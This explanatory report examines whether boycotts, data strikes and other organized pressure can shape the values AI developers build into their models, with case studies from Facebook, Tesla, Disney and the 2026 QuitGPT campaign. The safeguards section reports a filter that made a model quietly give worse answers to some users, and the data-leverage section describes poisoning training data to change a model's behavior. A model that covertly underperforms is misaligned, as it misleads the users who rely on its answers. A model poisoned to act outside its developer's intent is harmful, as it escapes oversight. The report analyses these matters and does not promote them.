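# Can organized users or data contributors shape the values AI developers build in?

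## How values get into AI models, and where outsiders can press

An AI model's built-in values are the dispositions, refusals, tone and limits on use that its developer gives it through data, feedback, written rules and deployment terms. They determine whether a chatbot will help with a question about explosives, how warmly it talks to a lonely user, and what each customer may use it for. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, make these decisions themselves, but they depend on other people for text, judgments of good and bad answers, revenue and public attention. Users, volunteer moderators, writers and performers have at various times tried to use this dependence as leverage, meaning the ability to change a company's decision by harming its interests or threatening to.

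How much leverage a group has depends partly on which stage of a model's making it can disturb.

### The stages at which a developer sets behavior

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. It picks up attitudes as well as grammar and facts, because the text is full of people praising, condemning and advising one another. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that model learned from more than 10 trillion tokens. The sources were the open web, partners' archives, ChatGPT users, vendors, hired professionals, and synthetic text from OpenAI's earlier models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists much the same sources, plus physical texts that the company acquired.

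The outsiders who matter for pretraining are website owners, publishers, and a very large number of people who wrote forum answers, reference articles and code, mostly without thinking of AI. A site can post an opt-out, a signal that developers should not collect its work for AI training. It usually goes in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, the programs that copy web pages. OpenAI says its crawler respects these instructions, and Anthropic says its crawler does so "where appropriate". Opting out keeps the crawler away from new pages, but OpenAI's crawled collection reaches back to about March 2013.

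Contributors also have trouble finding out whether a company used their work. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets its minimum contents. The requirement is partly meant to let people exercise their rights over copyright and personal data, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) graded 38 summaries, mostly giving a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No developer had named the specific websites it crawls, although the template asks for them. Forum members who want to strike over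 AI training may therefore not know which companies hold their posts.

After pretraining, the developer teaches the model how to answer. In the standard method, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict these judgments, called preference data, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model to produce more answers that the second scores highly. Paid raters do much of the comparing, but ordinary users contribute too. Anthropic may train on chats that users rate with the thumbs buttons, and on chats and coding sessions that users allow it to keep. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users switch off training on their conversations at any time, so they can withhold data and still use the product.

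Raters and users have less leverage than they might seem to, because a developer can partly replace them with its own models. Anthropic has Claude write example conversations and rank possible answers according to the company's written principles, and can use the output to train later models. As models do more of this work, the company loses less when people stop doing it.

Those written principles form the model specification, also called a constitution, in which a developer states how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes two kinds of provision. Hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, apply whatever anyone asks. Defaults apply until someone asks for something else, so the model will generally insult a user who asks it to. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's own rank highest, then those of the businesses that build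 on the model, then those of users. A user who dislikes a chatbot's tone can often just tell it to change, so organized pressure matters for what an individual cannot adjust, chiefly the hard rules, and for the defaults that everyone else will get.

Company staff write the specification. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and a group from several departments approves the result. OpenAI also considers public criticism, feedback forms and organized consultations, and credits them with many revisions. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts on its constitution. These outsiders have little leverage unless they have some other way to press the company, because it can finish the document without their advice.

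The model also may not change when the specification does. OpenAI says its models fall short of the document because training can lag behind a revision, can accidentally teach the wrong behavior, cannot cover every situation, and can produce right answers for reasons that fail in new settings. Protesters who win a new sentence in the specification still have to test whether the model follows it.

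After training, developers can influence a model more quickly with a system prompt, text they place before every conversation without changing the trained model. A system prompt is usually far shorter than a constitution. Anthropic's constitution runs to over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times as long as the system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). But a system prompt can be quite specific. In a passage of the Claude Opus 5 prompt that Willison reproduced, Anthropic tells the model to treat an export-control matter like any other current political topic, giving a fair account and no personal opinions.

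Developers also add safeguards such as filters, which block or redirect certain requests. One safeguard in Claude Fable 5 initially made the model give worse answers to some people working on the training of large models, without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. Data Science Dojo reported that researchers objected because a visible refusal would at least have shown them where the limit was. Anthropic later changed the safeguard to send such requests to an Opus model. Outsiders have little leverage here because a company needs nothing from them to write a filter or a system prompt, though their scrutiny can embarrass it in front of customers. The company can respond to that pressure without retraining a model, but it can reverse the change just as easily.

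The last stage is the contract. Usage policies set out what customers may do with a model, and the company enforces them by monitoring and by closing accounts. A contract can also determine which model a customer gets. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and has said some of its models for specialized uses do not fully fit it.

Customers provide AI developers with revenue, and at some companies most of it comes from large customers. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and that more than 1,000 of them have contracts above $1 million a year. OpenAI depends more visibly on the public, through subscriptions and a growing advertising business. Because revenue pays for every stage of model development, customers who leave can in principle put pressure on a developer at any stage, including those where outsiders provide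 no data or labor.

### Exit, voice and the free rider

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who think an organization is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty affects the choice, since people attached to an organization will put up with more before they leave and may argue harder in the meantime.

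Exit and voice each have a weakness as ways to change a model's values. Exit costs the company money but gives it almost no information about the customer's reasons. A cancelled subscription looks the same in the accounts whether the customer objected to a military contract, found a cheaper rival or lost a job. Customers who use voice can say exactly what they want changed, down to the wording of a refusal, but the company can ignore them without losing money. A boycott combines the two, since customers or advertisers together stop using or paying for a product and announce what would bring them back. Exit can also weaken voice. If the customers who care most about safety leave first, those who remain are the least likely to raise it.

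A person who considers only their own interests has little reason to join a boycott. Mancur Olson, another economist, explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a campaign wins a change that benefits everybody, people who did nothing enjoy it too, so each person has a reason to leave the effort to others. This is the free-rider problem, and Olson argued that it gets worse as the group grows.

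A single subscriber accounts for very little of OpenAI's revenue. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, put the company's annualized revenue at roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026. A subscriber who pays $20 a month contributes $240 a year, or about one part in 208 million. About 2.1 million such subscribers would have to cancel for a full year to reduce revenue by 1%, or $500 million. If they all came back after a month, the loss would be about $42 million, less than 0.1% of annual revenue.

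Suppose a subscriber values the change a campaign seeks at $1,000, and a year without the product would cost her $100 in inconvenience, beyond the fee she saves. If the campaign succeeds, she gets the $1,000 benefit whether or not she took part, so she should weigh the chance that her own cancellation causes it to succeed. If that chance is one in a million, joining costs her $100 for an expected benefit of a tenth of a cent.

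People do join boycotts, so the calculation is incomplete. Some want no part in what they think is wrong, whatever the effect. Others would lose much less than $100 by leaving, and almost nothing when a rival's chatbot is about as good. Organizers can discourage free riding by collecting pledges that bind only when enough others have signed, or by offering benefits only to participants. Organizing is also easier when a group has few members, each with a lot at stake. One business on a $1 million contract pays as much as about 4,200 subscribers at $240 each, and it can complain without first persuading anyone else.

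Scale also makes a consumer campaign difficult. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, including business accounts, and about 1.2 billion weekly users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). The 2.1 million people in the example are only about 2% of paying subscribers, yet they would still have to find one another, agree on a demand and stay away for a year.

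### Data as a source of leverage

Most of those weekly users pay nothing, so they have no fee to withhold, but they do produce data. In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021) argued that this gives the public a separate kind of power over technology companies. They wrote that a group exerts this power by taking, or threatening to take, actions with data that harm a company's technology or help its competitors' technology. They described three such actions.

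In a data strike, people withhold or delete data so that a company's models get worse, whether or not they keep using the product. For example, someone might keep shopping at Amazon but stop leaving reviews. This is easier than quitting, though the strikers usually suffer most from the poorer service. Deletion also needs legal support, because a company that erases a person's records may keep a model already trained on them. Vincent and colleagues cited a precedent from 2021, when the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

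Data poisoning means supplying altered data meant to change or damage what a model learns. Vincent and colleagues cited experiments in which poisoned items making up 3% of the training data, or even less than 1%, meaningfully changed how a classifier performed. But poisoning takes more skill than withholding data, it involves deception, and in the United States it may break computer-fraud law. If the company's engineers detect the bad data and discard it, the campaign has no more effect than a strike in which contributors withhold their data.

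With conscious data contribution, people give their data to a competitor of the company they want to pressure. This is appealing because of diminishing returns: each extra batch of data tends to improve a system less than the one before. Suppose a system's error is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of contributors. If one million people move their data from a company with 100 million contributors to a rival with one million, the company's error rises by about 0.5% and the rival's falls by about 29%. But a better product may not be enough to put pressure on the large company if the rival lacks capital or customers find switching a nuisance.

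Vincent and colleagues mainly considered recommender systems, search engines and image classifiers, and could draw on earlier simulations of data strikes, including one against a movie recommender. Today's language models are harder to target with a strike because they are trained on trillions of tokens from many sources, as well as synthetic text. Missing data makes a model less capable, usually in the areas the data covered, but a company can respond by buying a substitute without changing what the model refuses to do or how honest it is. Strikers who want a change in values need the company to notice the damage, connect it with their demand and decide that giving in would cost less than resisting. Poisoning, and the coordinated changes to data that researchers call algorithmic collective action, may instead alter a model's behavior without the company's agreement.

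### Judging a case

Four questions make it possible to compare a boycott with a moderators' protest or a data strike:

1. What did the group demand: a change in model behavior, transparency or safety, or something else, such as price, features or pay?
2. What measurable cost did it impose on the company?
3. What changed, and did the pressure cause the change?
4. Did the change last?

Even when a protest gets a lot of attention, its cost to the company is often unclear. Private companies publish little financial information, and organizers tend to count pledges, which are easier to make than cancellations. Revenue figures also need careful reading. OpenAI's $50 billion is a run rate, an informal measure that, as Forlini explains, usually takes revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day and projects it over a year.

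It is even harder to show that a protest caused a concession, meaning a change that at least partly meets a demand. The company may have already planned the change, or a regulator, a large customer or its own staff may have pressed for it in the same weeks. Or one bad decision may have caused both the protest and a fall in sales, with the company reacting only to the sales. Forlini's report on OpenAI shows how easily a protest could get credit for something it didn't cause. OpenAI's revenue had barely moved in two months and was about 20% below the company's internal expectations. The reported reasons included a poorly received model, at a time of strong competition from Google and Anthropic. If a boycott had been running that autumn, its organizers could have claimed that it caused the whole shortfall.

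MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* describes two cases from 2021 in which public pressure may have influenced a company, and the evidence is much stronger in the first. Millions of people deleted WhatsApp that January, after its owner, Facebook, announced that it would share WhatsApp data with the rest of the company, and many moved to Signal and Telegram. Facebook then delayed the change. A causal link is plausible because users objected to this specific policy and Facebook delayed it soon after they left, although a delay is much less than a withdrawal. The second case is Google's announcement that it would stop tracking individuals across the web. Vincent thought that tools which click on every ad, and so spoil the data, might have contributed, but conceded that only the company really knows how such a campaign affects its systems.

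Companies do not always have a reason to be truthful about whether outside pressure changed their decisions. A firm may credit its users with a change it wanted anyway, to appear responsive, or deny that a protest worked, to avoid encouraging another. Better evidence comes from internal documents, from a concession that matches an unusual demand in detail, or from a similar company that faced no protest and changed nothing. Apparent failures also need caution, because a company that refuses every demand may still avoid the next decision that would provoke a protest.

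How long a concession lasts depends partly on where the company made it. The company can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon and restore the old one the next week. A behavior trained into a model lasts as long as that model is in service, but the company can drop it from the next model, and the people who pushed for it may have stopped campaigning by then.

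## The 2020 advertiser boycott of Facebook and the wider record of boycotts

In the summer of 2020, American civil rights groups tried to change Facebook's content rules by cutting off some of its revenue. Facebook's users paid nothing, so the groups appealed to its advertisers. Their campaign, Stop Hate for Profit, is a close precedent for pressure on AI developers because it sought changes in how a product handles speech, and outside checks on those changes, rather than lower prices or new features.

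### Ten demands and a month without ads

The coalition, which included the NAACP, Color of Change, Free Press and the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), asked businesses on June 17 to pause their advertising on Facebook and Instagram through July. Stop Hate for Profit's *Facebook Product Recommendations* lists the coalition's ten demands. Five concerned content. The coalition wanted Facebook to remove groups devoted to white supremacy, militias, vaccine misinformation and similar causes, stop recommending hateful groups, flag hateful posts in private groups for human review, end its exemption for politicians, and change its policies to curb radicalization. Two concerned transparency: regular independent audits of hate and misinformation, with published results, and an audit of ads that had run beside content Facebook later removed, with refunds for the advertisers. The other three concerned staff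 and included demands for a top-level executive with civil rights expertise and a live employee to help people facing severe harassment.

More than 1,000 advertisers publicly joined the boycott, and ADL later counted more than 1,200 businesses and nonprofits. Some Unilever brands in the boycott still bought ads in July, though fewer, according to Pathmatics, a firm that estimates advertising spending (Fortune, 2020). Geico and Walmart cut their spending without joining.

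Facebook's 100 biggest advertisers in the first half of 2020 spent $221.4 million on the platform in the first 29 days of July, 12% less than the top 100 had spent a year earlier, according to Pathmatics estimates in Deccan Herald. The boycott may explain only part of the fall, because the pandemic had shrunk many advertising budgets. Only nine of the 100 had formally announced a pullback, according to ETCentric's *Evaluating Possible Impact of Recent Ad Boycott on Facebook*, and their combined spending fell from $26.2 million to $507,500. That drop equals about 0.14% of Facebook's $18.7 billion second-quarter revenue. An analyst in Fortune estimated the total loss for July at $200 million, or about 1% of a quarter's revenue.

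Facebook could absorb the boycott because most of its revenue came from a very large number of advertisers who each paid little. It had more than 9 million advertisers, and its chief financial officer, David Wehner, said the top 100 supplied roughly 16% of second-quarter revenue (Axios, *Facebook hate-speech boycott had little effect on revenue*, 2020). MarTech's *Did the Facebook Ads boycott actually work?* gave only 6%, a figure that rests partly on outside estimates. On Wehner's figure, the top 100 paid about $3 billion in the quarter and everyone else paid about $15.7 billion, an average of some $1,700 each for the quarter. If all of the top 100 had left for July, Facebook would have lost around $1 billion. Organizers would have needed about 1.7 million average small advertisers to leave for the month to cause the same loss, and many of those had few other places to advertise.

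Facebook's ad auctions further reduced the loss. Advertisers bid for each space, so when a large brand drops out, another bidder takes the space and Facebook loses only the difference in price.

Facebook's revenue rose 22% from a year earlier to $21.5 billion in the third quarter, which included the July boycott, and 33% to $28.1 billion in the fourth. Shopping had moved online during the pandemic, which may have offset losses from the boycott, but any losses were too small to interrupt the company's growth.

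The campaign was also due to end after July. Delacote (2011), in *Reasons for the (in)effectiveness of consumer boycotts*, treats a boycott as a war of attrition in which both sides lose something in each period and the side that can hold out longer wins. Some brands, such as Ben & Jerry's, extended their boycott, but many planned to return in August, so Facebook had a fair idea of how long it needed to wait.

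Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, met the coalition's leaders on July 7. In the NAACP's *Statement from Stop Hate For Profit on Meeting with Facebook*, they complained that he had offered the "same old defense" of hateful groups. A year later the coalition called progress "minimal at best" and was still asking Facebook to meet all ten demands.

By that account, Facebook met none of the demands in full but met some in part. In October 2020 it banned posts denying the Holocaust and groups promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory. In January 2021 it hired a vice president for civil rights, a less senior post than the coalition wanted, and said it would stop recommending political groups. It took no comparable steps on the demands for refunds and live help.

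It is unclear how much the boycott contributed even to Facebook's partial concessions. Facebook had promised a civil rights audit in 2018, as Stop Hate for Profit reminded advertisers, and the auditors published their final report during the boycott. The presidential election and the attack on the US Capitol also put pressure on the company. Facebook's parent company, Meta, reversed some of these gains in January 2025, when it loosened its rules on hateful speech.

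### How often boycotts win

Researchers have studied whether results like this are typical. Brayden King, a professor of management at Northwestern University, has studied US boycotts of publicly traded companies between 1990 and 2005. In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), he wrote that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win a concession, drawing on his own *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) and on Monroe Friedman's 1985 study of American boycotts of the 1970s. Scholars Strategy Network gives the success rate in King's 2008 paper as 25% of boycotted firms.

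"Some sort of concession" is a loose standard. One success in King's data is a 2001 boycott of Toyota over an advertisement that the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called racially stereotyped. Toyota pulled the advertisement and announced a 35% increase in its spending with minority businesses. Facebook's new vice president might also count as a concession, yet the coalition considered its campaign largely unsuccessful. The 25% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often boycotters get most of what they ask for.

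The rate is also probably too high for boycotts in general. King's 2011 sample contains 133 boycotts with 189 targets, and each boycott had appeared in at least one of five national newspapers. McDonnell and King built a similar sample for *Keeping up Appearances* (2013) and thought it likely that no company responded at all to the boycotts the press ignored. If there were three such failures for every boycott in the newspapers, a success rate of 25% would fall to about 6%. The data also leave out some successes, because a company that gives in privately before anyone announces a boycott is never counted. Newspaper reports can also be wrong. Garrett followed up 38 reported boycotts from the early 1980s for *Strategic Guidelines for Responding to Consumer Boycotts* (1987). Companies and activists told him that three had never happened, and he could not locate the groups behind another five.

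King's 2008 study found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a great deal of press coverage, and that the effect was stronger if the company's reputation had already declined. Sales seem to matter less. King said in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue, partly because shopping is habitual and partly because the protesters may never have been customers, as with animal rights activists boycotting KFC. He and his colleagues also looked at purchasing records and found that people who believed they had taken part in a boycott bought as much as people who had not supported it, according to Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?*.

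Investors do react to boycotts. For the 2011 study, King estimated how each company's share price would normally have moved over two days, given its usual relation to the market, and subtracted that from the actual movement. If a share that normally tracks the market falls by 1% while the market gains 0.5%, the abnormal return is minus 1.5 percentage points. According to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), prices fell by an average of half a percent after a boycott's announcement and by 0.7% for each later day of national coverage. For a company worth $10 billion, 0.7% is $70 million. These falls reflect the losses investors fear, which may be quite different from what the company eventually loses.

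The link between coverage and concessions also does not prove that coverage caused the concessions. Newspapers may give more space to boycotts that already look likely to win, or to accusations that would have embarrassed the company anyway. A company can also try to repair a damaged reputation without giving in. McDonnell and King counted press releases about good works, such as charity and environmental programs, from companies in 221 cases. The average rose from 2.4 in the six months before a boycott to 3.4 in the six months after. None of the later releases mentioned the boycott.

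Facebook doesn't fit King's pattern well. Its boycott drew enormous coverage, and scandals over privacy and elections had already hurt its reputation, so it should have been likely to concede. One explanation may be that conceding was a greater burden than a month of bad press. Delacote thinks the burden of conceding is crucial. Toyota had to withdraw one advertisement, while Facebook would have had to pay for audits and reviewers indefinitely, police private groups, and take sides against some politicians.

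### Tesla and Disney in 2025

Two cases from 2025 come with better sales figures than most boycotts, and they show how much depends on the method behind the number.

The first is Tesla. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025) estimated how many American sales the carmaker lost because of the politics of its chief executive, Elon Musk, between October 2022, when he bought Twitter, and April 2025. They compared monthly vehicle registrations in counties with different shares of Democratic voters, because a simple before-and-after comparison would also have counted sales lost to aging models and new competitors. Tesla purchases had been rising faster in Democratic counties than in Republican ones until October 2022, after which the pattern reversed.

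The economists estimated the sales lost to this reversal in two ways. The first method assumed that the earlier trend would otherwise have continued, which gave a loss of 1.02 million vehicles. The second compared Tesla's sales with those of other electric and hybrid cars in the same counties. Someone who rejects a Tesla usually buys a rival's car, which widens the gap by two vehicles, so the economists halved the gap and got a loss of 1.26 million. Both estimates assume that Musk's politics left Republican demand unchanged.

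Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) reported that industry analysts were skeptical. Tesla's US sales peaked at around 671,000 in 2023, while the higher estimate implies that it would have sold about 1.1 million a year without the Musk effect. Gillingham replied that Tesla could have managed the extra output. The direction of the effect seems secure, since Democratic counties turned away from Tesla while their purchases of other electric and hybrid cars kept growing, but its size is less certain.

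Much of this was exit without a campaign. People bought another car, and most of them probably made no demands of Tesla. Tesla's investors did, pleading with Musk to step back from his job in the Trump administration, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2025 he said he would spend less time on it, and he left at the end of May. The timing suggests that the pressure mattered, but the law limited his temporary appointment to 130 days a year in any case.

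Disney's critics had one clear demand in September 2025, which was that its network ABC bring back the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel. ABC had suspended him on September 17 over remarks about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Fortune (2025) reported that actors including Tatiana Maslany, who had starred in a Disney series, backed calls to cancel Disney's streaming services until he returned. He was back on the air after six days.

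Antenna, a research company that draws on banking records and other data from consumers who opt in, estimated that 3 million people cancelled Disney+ that month, up from an average of 1.2 million over the previous three months. Cancellations of Hulu, another Disney service, rose from an average of 1.9 million to 4.1 million. The figures exclude people who subscribe through bundles, as FOX 13 News' *Disney+, Hulu cancellations spiked after ABC pulled 'Jimmy Kimmel Live!'* noted.

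Some of those people would have left anyway. StreamTV Insider's *Did the Kimmel kerfuffle cause Disney+, Hulu churn to double?* pointed out that cancellation rates rose at most large streaming services in September, from an average of just under 5% to 7%, perhaps because of price increases elsewhere and the start of the football season. If Disney+ had followed the average, about 1.7 million people would have cancelled, so the boycott and any other causes specific to Disney would account for the other 1.3 million. The 1.3 million is probably an underestimate, because Disney's own losses helped raise the average. Disney+ also gained 2.18 million sign-ups, its best month since March, and some may have been returning boycotters.

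There is a good case that the boycott influenced Disney, which did exactly what the protesters wanted within a week. But writers and actors were also threatening to stop working with the company, and a studio cannot easily replace them.

### From a boycott to a rule inside a product

An AI developer that depends on consumer subscriptions has many small customers, as Facebook does, but it doesn't sell by auction. When a subscriber leaves, no other bidder takes her place, so the company loses her whole fee, minus what it saves by not serving her. She can also switch to a rival's chatbot more easily than a small business could replace Facebook. Both differences favored QuitGPT, the 2026 campaign to cancel ChatGPT. A developer that sells mainly to businesses is more exposed to a few large customers, as Anthropic is with its million-dollar contracts, but those customers would have to care about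 the same rule.

How hard it is to concede may matter more than either difference. A developer can make some changes to a model's behavior as easily as a company can drop an advertisement, by editing a system prompt. Other changes would require it to retrain a model, give up a large contract or accept outside audits for years, and a short boycott is unlikely to win those.

Boycotters also need to know whether they have won. Anyone could see that Kimmel was back on television, but nobody outside Facebook could tell how often it recommended hateful groups, which is why the coalition wanted independent audits as well as new rules. A public chatbot is easier to check, since campaigners can ask it the same few hundred questions before and after a promised change and publish the results. If a company or government agency uses a model in private, campaigners would have to rely on the developer's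 account or on an auditor with access.

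## The 2026 ChatGPT boycott over the Pentagon contract

The QuitGPT campaign started in January 2026 to protest the millions of dollars that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Donald Trump. Some organizers also objected that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement screened résumés with a tool built on an OpenAI model. In its early weeks the campaign reported about 17,000 pledges to cancel, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. At the end of February, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The boycott then grew much larger and added a demand about how the military could use those models.

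### From a refusal to an amended contract

In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to build prototypes of military tools. When the department later sought to move these tools onto classified networks, Anthropic would agree only if the contract banned domestic spying and autonomous weapons, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Anthropic used "autonomous weapons" to mean systems that can decide to strike a target without direct human oversight.

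The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted permission to use Anthropic's technology for "all lawful purposes". He warned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company would otherwise lose its contract and be officially labeled a security risk. Amodei refused. On Friday, February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, and Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. A few hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that his company had reached an agreement with the Pentagon. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that Altman had earlier sided with Amodei.

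The next day, OpenAI published excerpts from the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which listed three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as those of a "social credit" system. Critics replied that the excerpts allowed all lawful uses, and that much surveillance is lawful. On Monday, March 2, OpenAI announced additional wording. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Altman told employees the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

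| Subject | Text of February 28 | Addition of March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", consistent with the laws it lists | No intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws |
| Data bought from companies | No mention | The ban extends to "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
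| Intelligence agencies | Requires a defined foreign intelligence purpose but excludes no agency | OpenAI reports an assurance that agencies such as the NSA will not use its services; the quoted clauses do not include it |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | No change |

The most useful addition concerns data that the government buys. If the contract had mentioned only "private information", the military could still have used OpenAI's models on location records, browsing histories and financial data from commercial brokers, as Axios' *Scoop* pointed out. In 2021, Senator Ron Wyden's office found that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data and searched it without a warrant. Yet when someone on X asked whether the contract would allow the analysis of commercial data at scale, Katrina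 Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, answered that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do this. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* cited a declassified 2022 government report to show that she was wrong.

Lawyers disagreed about how much the new text would prevent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it a significant improvement on surveillance but said it did nothing about autonomous weapons. Others thought the word "intentionally" left a large gap. US agencies have long distinguished spying on Americans on purpose from collecting their messages while watching foreigners, which they call incidental collection and regard as legal. If an analyst gave a model ten million purchased location records and asked it to find a foreign agent's contacts, the model would trace the movements of a great many Americans, and the department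 could say that it had not intentionally put any of them under surveillance.

The contract excerpts also leave "surveillance", "tracking" and "monitoring" undefined. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would consider it "surveillance" to build dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. Carson has an interest in the matter because he co-founded a political committee that Anthropic partly funds. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, also had doubts and said OpenAI could settle the question only by releasing the contract.

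The assurance about intelligence agencies is weaker still. OpenAI said any work for them would need a new agreement, and Mulligan named the NSA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Carson did not believe the contract contained this provision, because such a provision would keep OpenAI's models out of intelligence analysis during the war with Iran. Even if the contract does contain it, the assurance covers only some of the military's secretive work. Poulson found in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that when OpenAI made the March 2 statement, it had a $3.5 million contract with the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch, which has shared a leader with the NSA.

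The new wording may never have become binding. OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on it but not formally signed it when Axios reported the change. In September, The Intercept described more than 400 pages of contract records obtained by suing the government. They include an amended OpenAI contract dated February 27, in which the government had blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section. The article mentions no later document containing the March 2 text. OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, told the outlet that the signed agreement reflected the company's restrictions. He listed the same three limits as in February but did not mention purchased data or intelligence agencies. As of September, outsiders could not confirm that the March additions were in force.

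The records also led to a dispute about refusals, which are among a model's built-in values. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that one document contained a request for OpenAI to provide a model with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this document was the signed contract, then retracted this within hours. OpenAI said the document was an early draft and that it had rejected the phrase. If so, the company protected its models' refusals in a private negotiation, and no protester could have known about the request.

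### What the boycott cost

QuitGPT's totals rose quickly, but they combined very different kinds of support. In the first days of March, the campaign claimed that 1.5 million people had taken action, which could mean cancelling a subscription, sharing a message or signing up on its website (Farrant, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*). Soon afterwards the total was 2.5 million, including people who had only pledged to stop using the app (FOX 4, *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*). Later that spring, the organizers told the nonprofit Psst.org that 4.5 million people had joined through social media and a petition. They said they had directly caused just over 200,000 subscription cancellations, or about 4% of that total.

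Some coverage did not make this distinction. MediaPost reported 1.5 million cancellations of paid subscriptions, more than seven times the organizers' later estimate. In the introduction to its interview, *Raving Against the Machine*, Psst.org credited the campaign with mobilizing over four million people to cancel.

Whether the boycott cost OpenAI more than the Pentagon contract could bring in depends on how many subscribers cancelled. The organizers' own estimate was 200,000. At $20 a month, that many subscribers pay $48 million a year, about 0.1% of OpenAI's revenue at its November 2026 pace. The contract is worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year, so the boycott cost OpenAI less than half of what the contract could bring in, even if all those subscribers stayed away for a year. With 1.5 million cancellations, the loss would have been $360 million, and OpenAI would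 have done better to turn the contract down. The organizers also claimed that the company's market value fell by $1.5 billion. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so this claim must rest on an assumed value of about $7,500 per subscriber.

Data on app use come from firms with no stake in the campaign, though they measure something different. Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app 295% more often on Saturday, February 28, than on the day before. The usual daily change was about 9%. Landymore took these figures from Sensor Tower, a market research firm. Removing the app doesn't cancel a subscription, and many of those people had probably never paid. One-star reviews rose by 775% that Saturday, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*, while downloads fell by 13% (The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*).

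The uninstalls continued well beyond the first weekend and peaked in the week of March 9–15 at about three times their average level, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026). They had fallen back toward the average by the time TechRadar published *The end of the AI honeymoon?*, which covered figures through May.

Meanwhile, ChatGPT lost market share but gained users. Its share of people using AI assistants worldwide fell from about 50% in January to 46.4% in May, when it had more than 1.1 billion monthly users. Google's Gemini had 27.7%, or 662 million users, and Claude had 10.3%, or 245 million, according to TechRadar and The American Bazaar. OpenAI's own count of weekly users rose from 900 million in February to 1.2 billion in September.

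The boycott can explain very little of that fall in global share. If 1.1 billion users make up 46.4% of the market, the whole market has about 2.4 billion. If all 4.5 million QuitGPT supporters had left ChatGPT for a rival, its share would have dropped by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with the 3.6 it lost. Others may have quit over the contract without joining the campaign, but it would take tens of millions of them to account for most of the rest of the fall.

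Gemini probably took a large part of the rest. Huang attributes Gemini's growth, especially in Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea, to its inclusion on Android phones and in other Google services. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* also cites Google's reach as the main reason to expect further losses for ChatGPT. Neither explanation involves the Pentagon. Calculating the exact split would require comparable January figures for Gemini and Claude.

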